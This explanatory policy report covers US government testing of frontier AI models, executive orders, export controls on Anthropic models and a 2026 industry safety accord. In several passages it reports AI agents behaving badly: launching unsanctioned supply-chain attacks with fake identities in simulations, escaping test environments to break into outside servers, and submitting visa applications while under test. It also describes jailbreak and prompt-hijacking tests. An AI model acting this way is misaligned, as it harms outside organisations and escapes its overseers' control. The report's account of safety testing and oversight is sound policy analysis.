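# Turning voluntary AI model testing into law: evaluation criteria, continuous monitoring and statutory backing

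## How frontier models are tested, and what "voluntary" has meant

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models write software, answer scientific questions and work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Many bills define frontier models by the computation used to train them, usually more than 10^26 operations. Governments want to test these models before public release because the same abilities could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, and because an agent may do harm that nobody asked for. Laws and bills use the term "catastrophic risk" for the worst outcomes, mass casualties or very large damage, though their thresholds differ.

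The US government's testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither can order a developer to hand over a model. American testing relies on voluntary agreements with companies and on presidential action, though a growing number of bills in Congress would require testing by law.

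### What happens in an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluation criteria are the published rules for what testers examine, how they examine it, and what result is acceptable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a useful example because its 21 pages give both scores and methods. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and run it on their own computers.

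**Access.** Anyone can download an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the sharing platform Hugging Face, ran it on its own cloud servers, and published its results in July, weeks after the model's public release. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders send queries to its servers, so testing before release requires the developer's cooperation. Pre-release access means a developer gives a government or outside tester the model for a set time before the public gets it. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, since a refusal reveals little about whether the model could answer the question. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

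Much of the work of testing a model is setting it up properly. To rule out configuration errors in its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also found that mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

**Dangerous capabilities.** Cyber skill is the easiest to measure, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. One of CAISI's benchmarks, ExploitBench, covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable build and the patch that fixes it, and must write the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 kinds of success, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code, and the score is the share the model achieves across the set. Another of CAISI's benchmarks, CTF-Archive, consists of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into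 a system to find a hidden string. The table compares GLM-5.2 with two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI, and adds a software test and a school mathematics test for contrast.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
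| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The mathematics test no longer distinguishes the models, but their scores differ widely on the cyber and software tests. CAISI combines results from many tests into one score using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. Every 400 points on the resulting scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher. By this measure, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older, and its cyber ability level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is about four months older.

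Single puzzles reveal little about whether a model could carry out a whole attack, so testers build cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must work through step by step. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes its newest range, Zero Energy, which imitates a well-designed company network and has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore evidence of what the model can do, but only weak evidence of what a customer could do with the public version against a defended company.

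Biology is harder to test because nobody will let a model's user try to make a pathogen, so testers use substitute tasks. AISI has models write laboratory protocols and troubleshoot failed experiments. Governments mainly want to know the uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with a search engine and a textbook. NIST has draft guidance on measuring uplift, open for comment until February 22, 2027.

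Loss of control is a different kind of risk because it concerns what a model does unasked. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI gave the model before OpenAI released it, to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Another AI system simulated the whole scenario, so no action reached a real machine. The model invented fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that others will install. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rate, which AISI found was higher than for two earlier OpenAI models. The testers had again switched off the filters that would normally block such activity, and a simulated rate need not carry over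 to real use. However, AISI also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine cyber evaluations.

In **safeguard tests**, testers turn the model's protections back on and try to get past them. These protections include the model's trained refusals and separate filters around it. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, then tried again using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were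 correct.

CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but it was hijacked sooner than the American closed models when CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. As CAISI noted, all these results understate the danger of an open-weight model in one respect, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine can remove its refusals.

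The GLM-5.2 assessment compares the model with its rivals. It sets no score above which a model would be unfit for release, and CAISI could not have enforced one. When an unreleased American model is tested, the results go to the developer and the government, and the developer decides whether to change anything. By May 2026, NIST had counted more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Only some of these evaluations have been made public.

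### From the 2023 commitments to today's CAISI

Government testing of AI models in the United States began with voluntary commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made at the White House in July 2023. Among other things, they agreed to have internal and external testers examine their models before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to share information about risks. Eight more companies joined in September. No agency was responsible for checking compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

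President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, went further. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of their own safety tests. The order did not require government testing or give any official the power to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports quarterly, but never finalised it.

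Testing by agreement developed alongside the order. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023. In August 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. It then worked with the British institute to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and AISI published accounts of the two tests in November and December.

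President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the compulsory reporting duty but left the voluntary agreements in place. This is slightly odd, because people sometimes describe executive action as firmer than voluntary agreements.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI and serve as industry's main point of contact in government (NIST, 2025). Explaining the approach at an awards ceremony a few days earlier, he had said that people want to know whether someone has checked a model, but "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, and on May 5, 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft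 and xAI. Executive Order 14409 followed in June, with a voluntary framework for early government access.

The office has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The House proposals of June 2026 still use the abbreviation CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's mandate is to make voluntary agreements and lead evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples do not include loss of control, the subject of the British test above.

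CAISI is small for the job. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The AP also reported that the office had lost staff and had no permanent leader. One director had lasted days in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. CAISI had also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could keep awkward findings quiet, while others think it might bring CAISI more money and standing.

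Lawmakers are discussing more money for CAISI. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until the right figure was clearer, Roll Call reported.

### Five degrees of legal force

People use "voluntary" for arrangements of quite different strength, and "government testing" for some that are not voluntary. These arrangements differ in who can change them and what happens to someone who ignores them.

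| Instrument | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The company, whenever it likes | Bad publicity; possibly a deception case |
| Signed agreement | The company and the agency together; either can usually leave | Usually the end of cooperation |
| Executive order | The president or a successor, by signature; courts can block it | Officials answer to the president; a company faces a penalty only if a statute supplies one |
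| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto; courts can strike it down | Whatever the text provides, such as fines or court orders |
| Agency rule under a statute | The agency, after public notice and comment; Congress or the courts can undo it | The penalties of the statute behind it |

Voluntary promises can have some legal force. Most leading developers publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out their procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and a company that misdescribes its safety work to customers may be deceiving them. The Federal Trade Commission already applies consumer protection law to claims about AI safety, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). The law firm also noted that a voluntary standard becomes an obligation for any company whose federal contract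 includes it. Neither route covers a company that makes no safety promises and sells nothing to the government.

The signed agreements between CAISI and the developers add a named counterpart and a working procedure. It is hard to judge how much more they add, because the Commerce Department announced the 2026 agreements without disclosing their details.

An executive order instructs the executive branch. It can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted, which is why Biden's order needed the Defense Production Act. A company that wilfully refused a lawful demand for information under that act risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine alone would hardly matter to a developer with billions in revenue.

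A statute can create new legal duties. It can require testing, or require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model. It can also introduce licensing, which requires government approval before a model is released. A federal statute can also displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. President Trump tried to prepare for preemption with an order in December 2025, but as of May 2026 the law firm K&L Gates judged the effort incomplete, and state laws still applied.

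Statutes on technical subjects tend to leave the details to an agency, which fills them in through rulemaking. The agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, and issues a final rule that binds like law. A statute on AI testing might require only that developers test for biological risk, and let the agency specify which test and what score. An agency can revise a rule faster than Congress can amend a law, but this still takes months or years, while new models arrive every few weeks.

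### What the proposals set out to fix

Developers can refuse to have their models tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI "has no legal power to compel companies to share models" and depends on their goodwill. The same is true of CAISI. In practice, developers cooperate more than this suggests. Five of the largest American developers have signed testing agreements, and they often hand over versions without safeguards, which they would not do just for show. But neither the 2024 nor the May 2026 announcement names Meta, and a tester who depends on a developer for access to its next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Where the government does not test, the public has to rely on the company or on a tester the company chose, which is a central complaint of the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need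 An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026).

Some bills would make access compulsory. Others would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors licensed by the government to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISI license IVOs and would give CAISI $100 million a year, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

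Testers often keep their criteria private, and the criteria vary from one tester to the next, so the same model can be rated quite differently. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on CAISI's unpublished PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. AISI, using its own tasks, agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber problems, but found it only as good as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. Scores can differ even when evaluators use the same public test. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because their prompts, tools and computing budgets differ.

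Test questions are kept secret for good reasons: published questions leak into training data, and a list of the most useful questions about pathogens is itself a hazard. But testers can still disclose their method and the result that would count as a failure. CAISI took a step in this direction with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, when it committed to a set of benchmarks before it knew the scores. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risk from its partnership with CAISI, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Common standards are some way off. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) called it "notoriously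 difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend. A law that demands fixed criteria will face that difficulty however it is worded.

The remaining complaint is that a review typically happens once, around release. This is a little unfair to CAISI's agreements, which also provide for assessment after deployment, but neither developers nor the government have a duty to reassess a model. A model's abilities can change after a test. AISI found that agents solve harder tasks when testers raise the cap on their computing, so the same weights can become more dangerous when someone spends more on running them. Developers also add tools and retrain models that are already on sale. This is why there is interest in continuous monitoring, which means repeated testing and reporting throughout a model's life, including after changes and during use inside the company. Monitoring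 internal use may prove the most important part, because a developer can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

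## The 2026 executive order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company held it back from wide release. That announcement started the process that led to Executive Order 14409, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that President Trump postponed a White House ceremony in May because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. He signed the order less than two weeks later, on June 2. The White House said on social media that it was not conducting AI model oversight, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

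### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) takes up three pages in the Federal Register and is largely about defending computer networks. Section 3 deals with testing and applies to "covered frontier models", which the order leaves agencies to define. They must develop a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models cross it. Biological weapons and loss of control play no part in the definition. Biden's order had a public computing threshold, so developers could work out for themselves whether they had to report, but under the new order they have to ask.

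The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design a "voluntary framework". Under it, developers could ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. In the order's text, the 30 days run up to the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so the public might wait much longer than a month. News reports usually describe the 30 days as running up to public release.

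Trusted partners are meant to give defenders a head start. A model that finds security holes is as useful for closing them as for breaking in, as long as the people running hospitals and banks get it first. Under the order, agencies should make access easier for organizations including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE.

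The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, are responsible for the framework. They must consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. CAISI does not appear in the text. The order also does not specify what happens after a worrying result. A model that crosses the threshold becomes eligible for early government access but is not deemed unfit for release, and nobody has to test it again once it is on sale.

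Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". As an article in the online law journal Just Security pointed out, the order invokes no statute that could have supported such a requirement, so the clause was a smaller concession than it appears.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added cybersecurity safeguards, on June 9. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested the model with the government beforehand and had received approval to deploy it. On Friday, June 12, ten days after the executive order was signed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used statutory authority to order Anthropic to suspend exports of Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Reuters obtained a copy of his letter to Anthropic's chief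 executive, Dario Amodei, and described it in a story that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national. This included foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, DW reported. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. It had ninety minutes to do so, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit later filed in a suit over the framework. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

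The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic said officials had told it of a jailbreak that defeated the safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. The company said the jailbreak had uncovered only "minor" flaws, which other publicly available models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter that Sunday and asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

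This is hard to settle from outside because the government has published neither the jailbreak nor its own test results. But Anthropic's reply raises a question that published criteria would have answered. If other models could find the same flaws, either they also needed withdrawing or the flaws did not justify withdrawing this one.

Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The company had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted the speculation and suggested that Commerce could end it by publishing guidance on the threat and on what a company must do to remove it. The suspicion is understandable, but two weeks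 later officials also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the government, to restrict its next model.

Lutnick invoked a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a transaction it could previously carry out freely. Just Security explained that Commerce regularly sends such letters to American chip exporters about particular customers, often in China, and does not publish them, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

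It is doubtful that the act reaches this far. Customers of Fable 5 receive only the text that the model produces on Anthropic's servers, not the model itself, and export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access. The government's most likely argument is that showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this is strained, because a model's future outputs do not exist yet and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. The department could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the entry for model weights was due to come from a Biden-era rule that the department rescinded under Trump in May 2025.

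These doubts did not help Anthropic at the time. It complied within hours and negotiated with the government, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. In late June the government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of trusted partners. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1, nineteen days after the letter. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security in the meantime. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law did not require such a review.

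### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26, while Anthropic's were still under export controls. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, without needing a letter, it began with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this on social media as "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the models generally available as fast as it could.

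RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also objected to making such government vetting "the long-term default", while describing cooperation as the best route to a wider release. On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for the broad launch, which followed the next day and ended a thirteen-day restriction.

Officials cited no statute for this request, and OpenAI could presumably have refused. But it had good reason to agree, because its main competitor had just lost its two best models in an afternoon under a law that carries criminal penalties, and a short delay was minor by comparison. OpenAI might have agreed anyway. It had been giving the government early access since 2024, and a developer may have its own reasons to let defenders use a powerful cyber model first. Still, the request went further than those earlier agreements,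 under which testers examined a model while the developer kept control of the launch. This time the government was influencing who could use the model and when.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had been finished on time, but declined to describe it. The official said it was not classified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark quoted in the complaint. The next day officials showed the framework to companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

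Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither phrase is clearly defined. During the 30-day review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could access them and detailed logs of who did. Various administration officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. The review would probably not cover many companies with less advanced systems.

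The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. This makes practical sense, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But only a review before release could make a difference to an open-weight model, so the exclusion is odd on security grounds. Officials seem to have noticed this, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that they told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models.

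Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form rather than early versions. Testing these models makes sense if the aim is to learn what customers will be able to do, but it misses what happens earlier inside the company. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI and two outside groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks. As Protect Democracy complained, the researchers working on this failure cannot know whether the government's review tests for it. The order gives little reason to think it does, because its benchmarks measure how well a model can hack, and the July incident also depended on the models' readiness to hack without being asked.

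Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. By mid-September it had 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, said they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The nonprofit then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the list that came with the refusal.

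| Withheld records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners were cleared | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

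The listed messages begin the day before OpenAI's limited launch, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing partners while they were still writing the rules for doing so. They were still clearing partners in mid-September. The government said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies submit their customers and officials decide who may get access first. The draft order is the only record the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority. The national security exemption protects classified information, which seems hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

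### The administration's case

The administration's best argument is that it had to act quickly. Fable 5 was already in public use, and if Lutnick was right about the danger, a foreign intelligence service could have been exploiting it that weekend. A process with notice, a hearing and the agreement of several agencies would have taken weeks. Even the Center for American Progress, which is very critical of the June action, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

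Flexibility is also a reasonable argument. A threshold written into law can go out of date as cheaper training methods appear, while the NSA can change its benchmarks whenever attackers' methods change. The order presents this light-touch approach as a deliberate choice and criticises "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening lines. Commerce could also lift its controls as quickly as it imposed them, and officials could discuss extending the framework to open models within days of finishing it.

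The case for secrecy is more mixed. Publishing the tasks that worry the NSA would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on them. Hackers could use the names of trusted partners to learn which companies hold an unreleased model. In its October letter the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But most critics are not asking for the tests themselves. Protect Democracy asked for the procedure, the terms of participation and the way officials choose partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to the president on September 9, conceded that there may be good reasons to withhold some portions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposed keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a computing or capability threshold,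 so that developers would know whether they were under review.

Secrecy also works against the framework's design. Companies that were not at the August meeting may decline to take part because they do not know what they would be agreeing to, people in the industry told Semafor (*White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). Secrecy has also spread to testing that used to be partly public. CAISI stopped publishing reports because administration officials told it to pause them while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

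### Is this licensing?

Critics on both left and right think the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made this argument on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

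Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, set out the argument in most detail in August. He argued that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets early access, and tells the company when it may launch. He saw the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to everyone else. He also worried that a president could favour one political party by secretly naming it a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) again called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

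The description fits the events of June and July fairly well, since Anthropic literally needed a licence and OpenAI waited for approval. It fits less well as an account of a settled system, because two cases in one month, one of them a request, do not establish that every developer needs permission for every model. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, which the order provides for but which companies also did before the order. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried refusing, so the consequences of a refusal are unknown.

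In some ways an actual licensing law would treat developers better. A licence applicant normally knows the standard, gets a decision with reasons, and can appeal to a court. Anthropic had reportedly obtained the government's approval for Fable 5, but the model was withdrawn three days after launch. Whatever that approval was, the company could not rely on it. The order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government.

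### The objection in Congress

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected on June 2, the day the order was signed, that it relies on companies' consent, and he then prepared his own bill. The export controls that came after his objection complicate it, because they showed that the government had considerable leverage over an unwilling company, at least while nobody challenged its reading of the export law. But Congress had not given the government a power designed for this purpose, with a standard for using it. The consent problem remains for a developer that never submits its model, and the accord that the White House reached with leading developers in September is also voluntary.

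Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) would replace the order's voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). This would keep the intelligence agency at the centre of testing. Conner's proposals focus more on the government's conduct. He wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, provided that the administration discloses its use, the company can go to court, and perhaps Congress can override the decision. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework, and Conner wanted hearings on the Anthropic and OpenAI episodes.

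## The White House accord of September 2026 and its audit deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document on AI safety at the White House. xAI is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, so later announcements list SpaceX instead. That summer, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

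The document is usually called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's name for all AI. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump made the term official in an order he signed the same day. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but the accord is about the models that companies are training and selling now.

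### What the companies agreed to

The companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. The table adds the dates the White House announced on December 3.

| Commitment | What it involves | Date | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats; stop models from entering technical systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | What counts as a failure; when the controls must be fully working |
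| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems are fixed | December 31 | Whether the team can delay a launch |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31 | When the work must finish; what the auditor may see; who reads the result |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by January 31 | What happens if management disagrees |

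The accord goes further in some ways than Executive Order 14409, whose benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. It also covers biological and chemical threats and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It applies during training, so in principle it covers models that a company uses internally and never sells. The summer's incidents happened during testing, so a review just before public release would have come too late to prevent them.

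However, the outside auditor examines the company's controls rather than testing the model. An evaluator might ask a model to break into a simulated network and record how far it gets. An auditor might check whether the company ran such a test, whether anyone read the results, and whether the alarm went off when it should have. Both are useful, but a company could meet the audit commitment without any outsider testing its model. The voluntary commitments of 2023 were clearer on this point because they included external testing before release.

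The accord also sets no standard for the auditor to apply. The auditor is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company's policy is to review one in every hundred logs of its agents' activity, it would pass by reviewing that many, even if an unreviewed log recorded an agent breaking into a server. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, which might lead to a common minimum standard, but they would write it themselves.

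"Independent" is also undefined, for both auditors and directors. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors who would sit on the committee overseeing his company. Even so, a board committee that hears directly from safety staff could be valuable, because warnings that can bypass management have a better chance of being heard. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

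None of the four commitments gives the government access to a model, requires a company to publish an audit, or prevents the release of a model whose controls have failed. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord. Meta signed it, although it was not part of the testing agreements that CAISI announced in 2024 and 2026.

### The task force and its deadlines

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term and so has experience of company audits. The vice chairs include Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Ruberry (2026) identified in *Trump unveils AI task force* as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

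The task force acted before it had a charter. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while under test, and the incident prompted the task force's first "action", according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning went beyond the accord, which does not require companies to report incidents to the government. Michael is to build a reporting system to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

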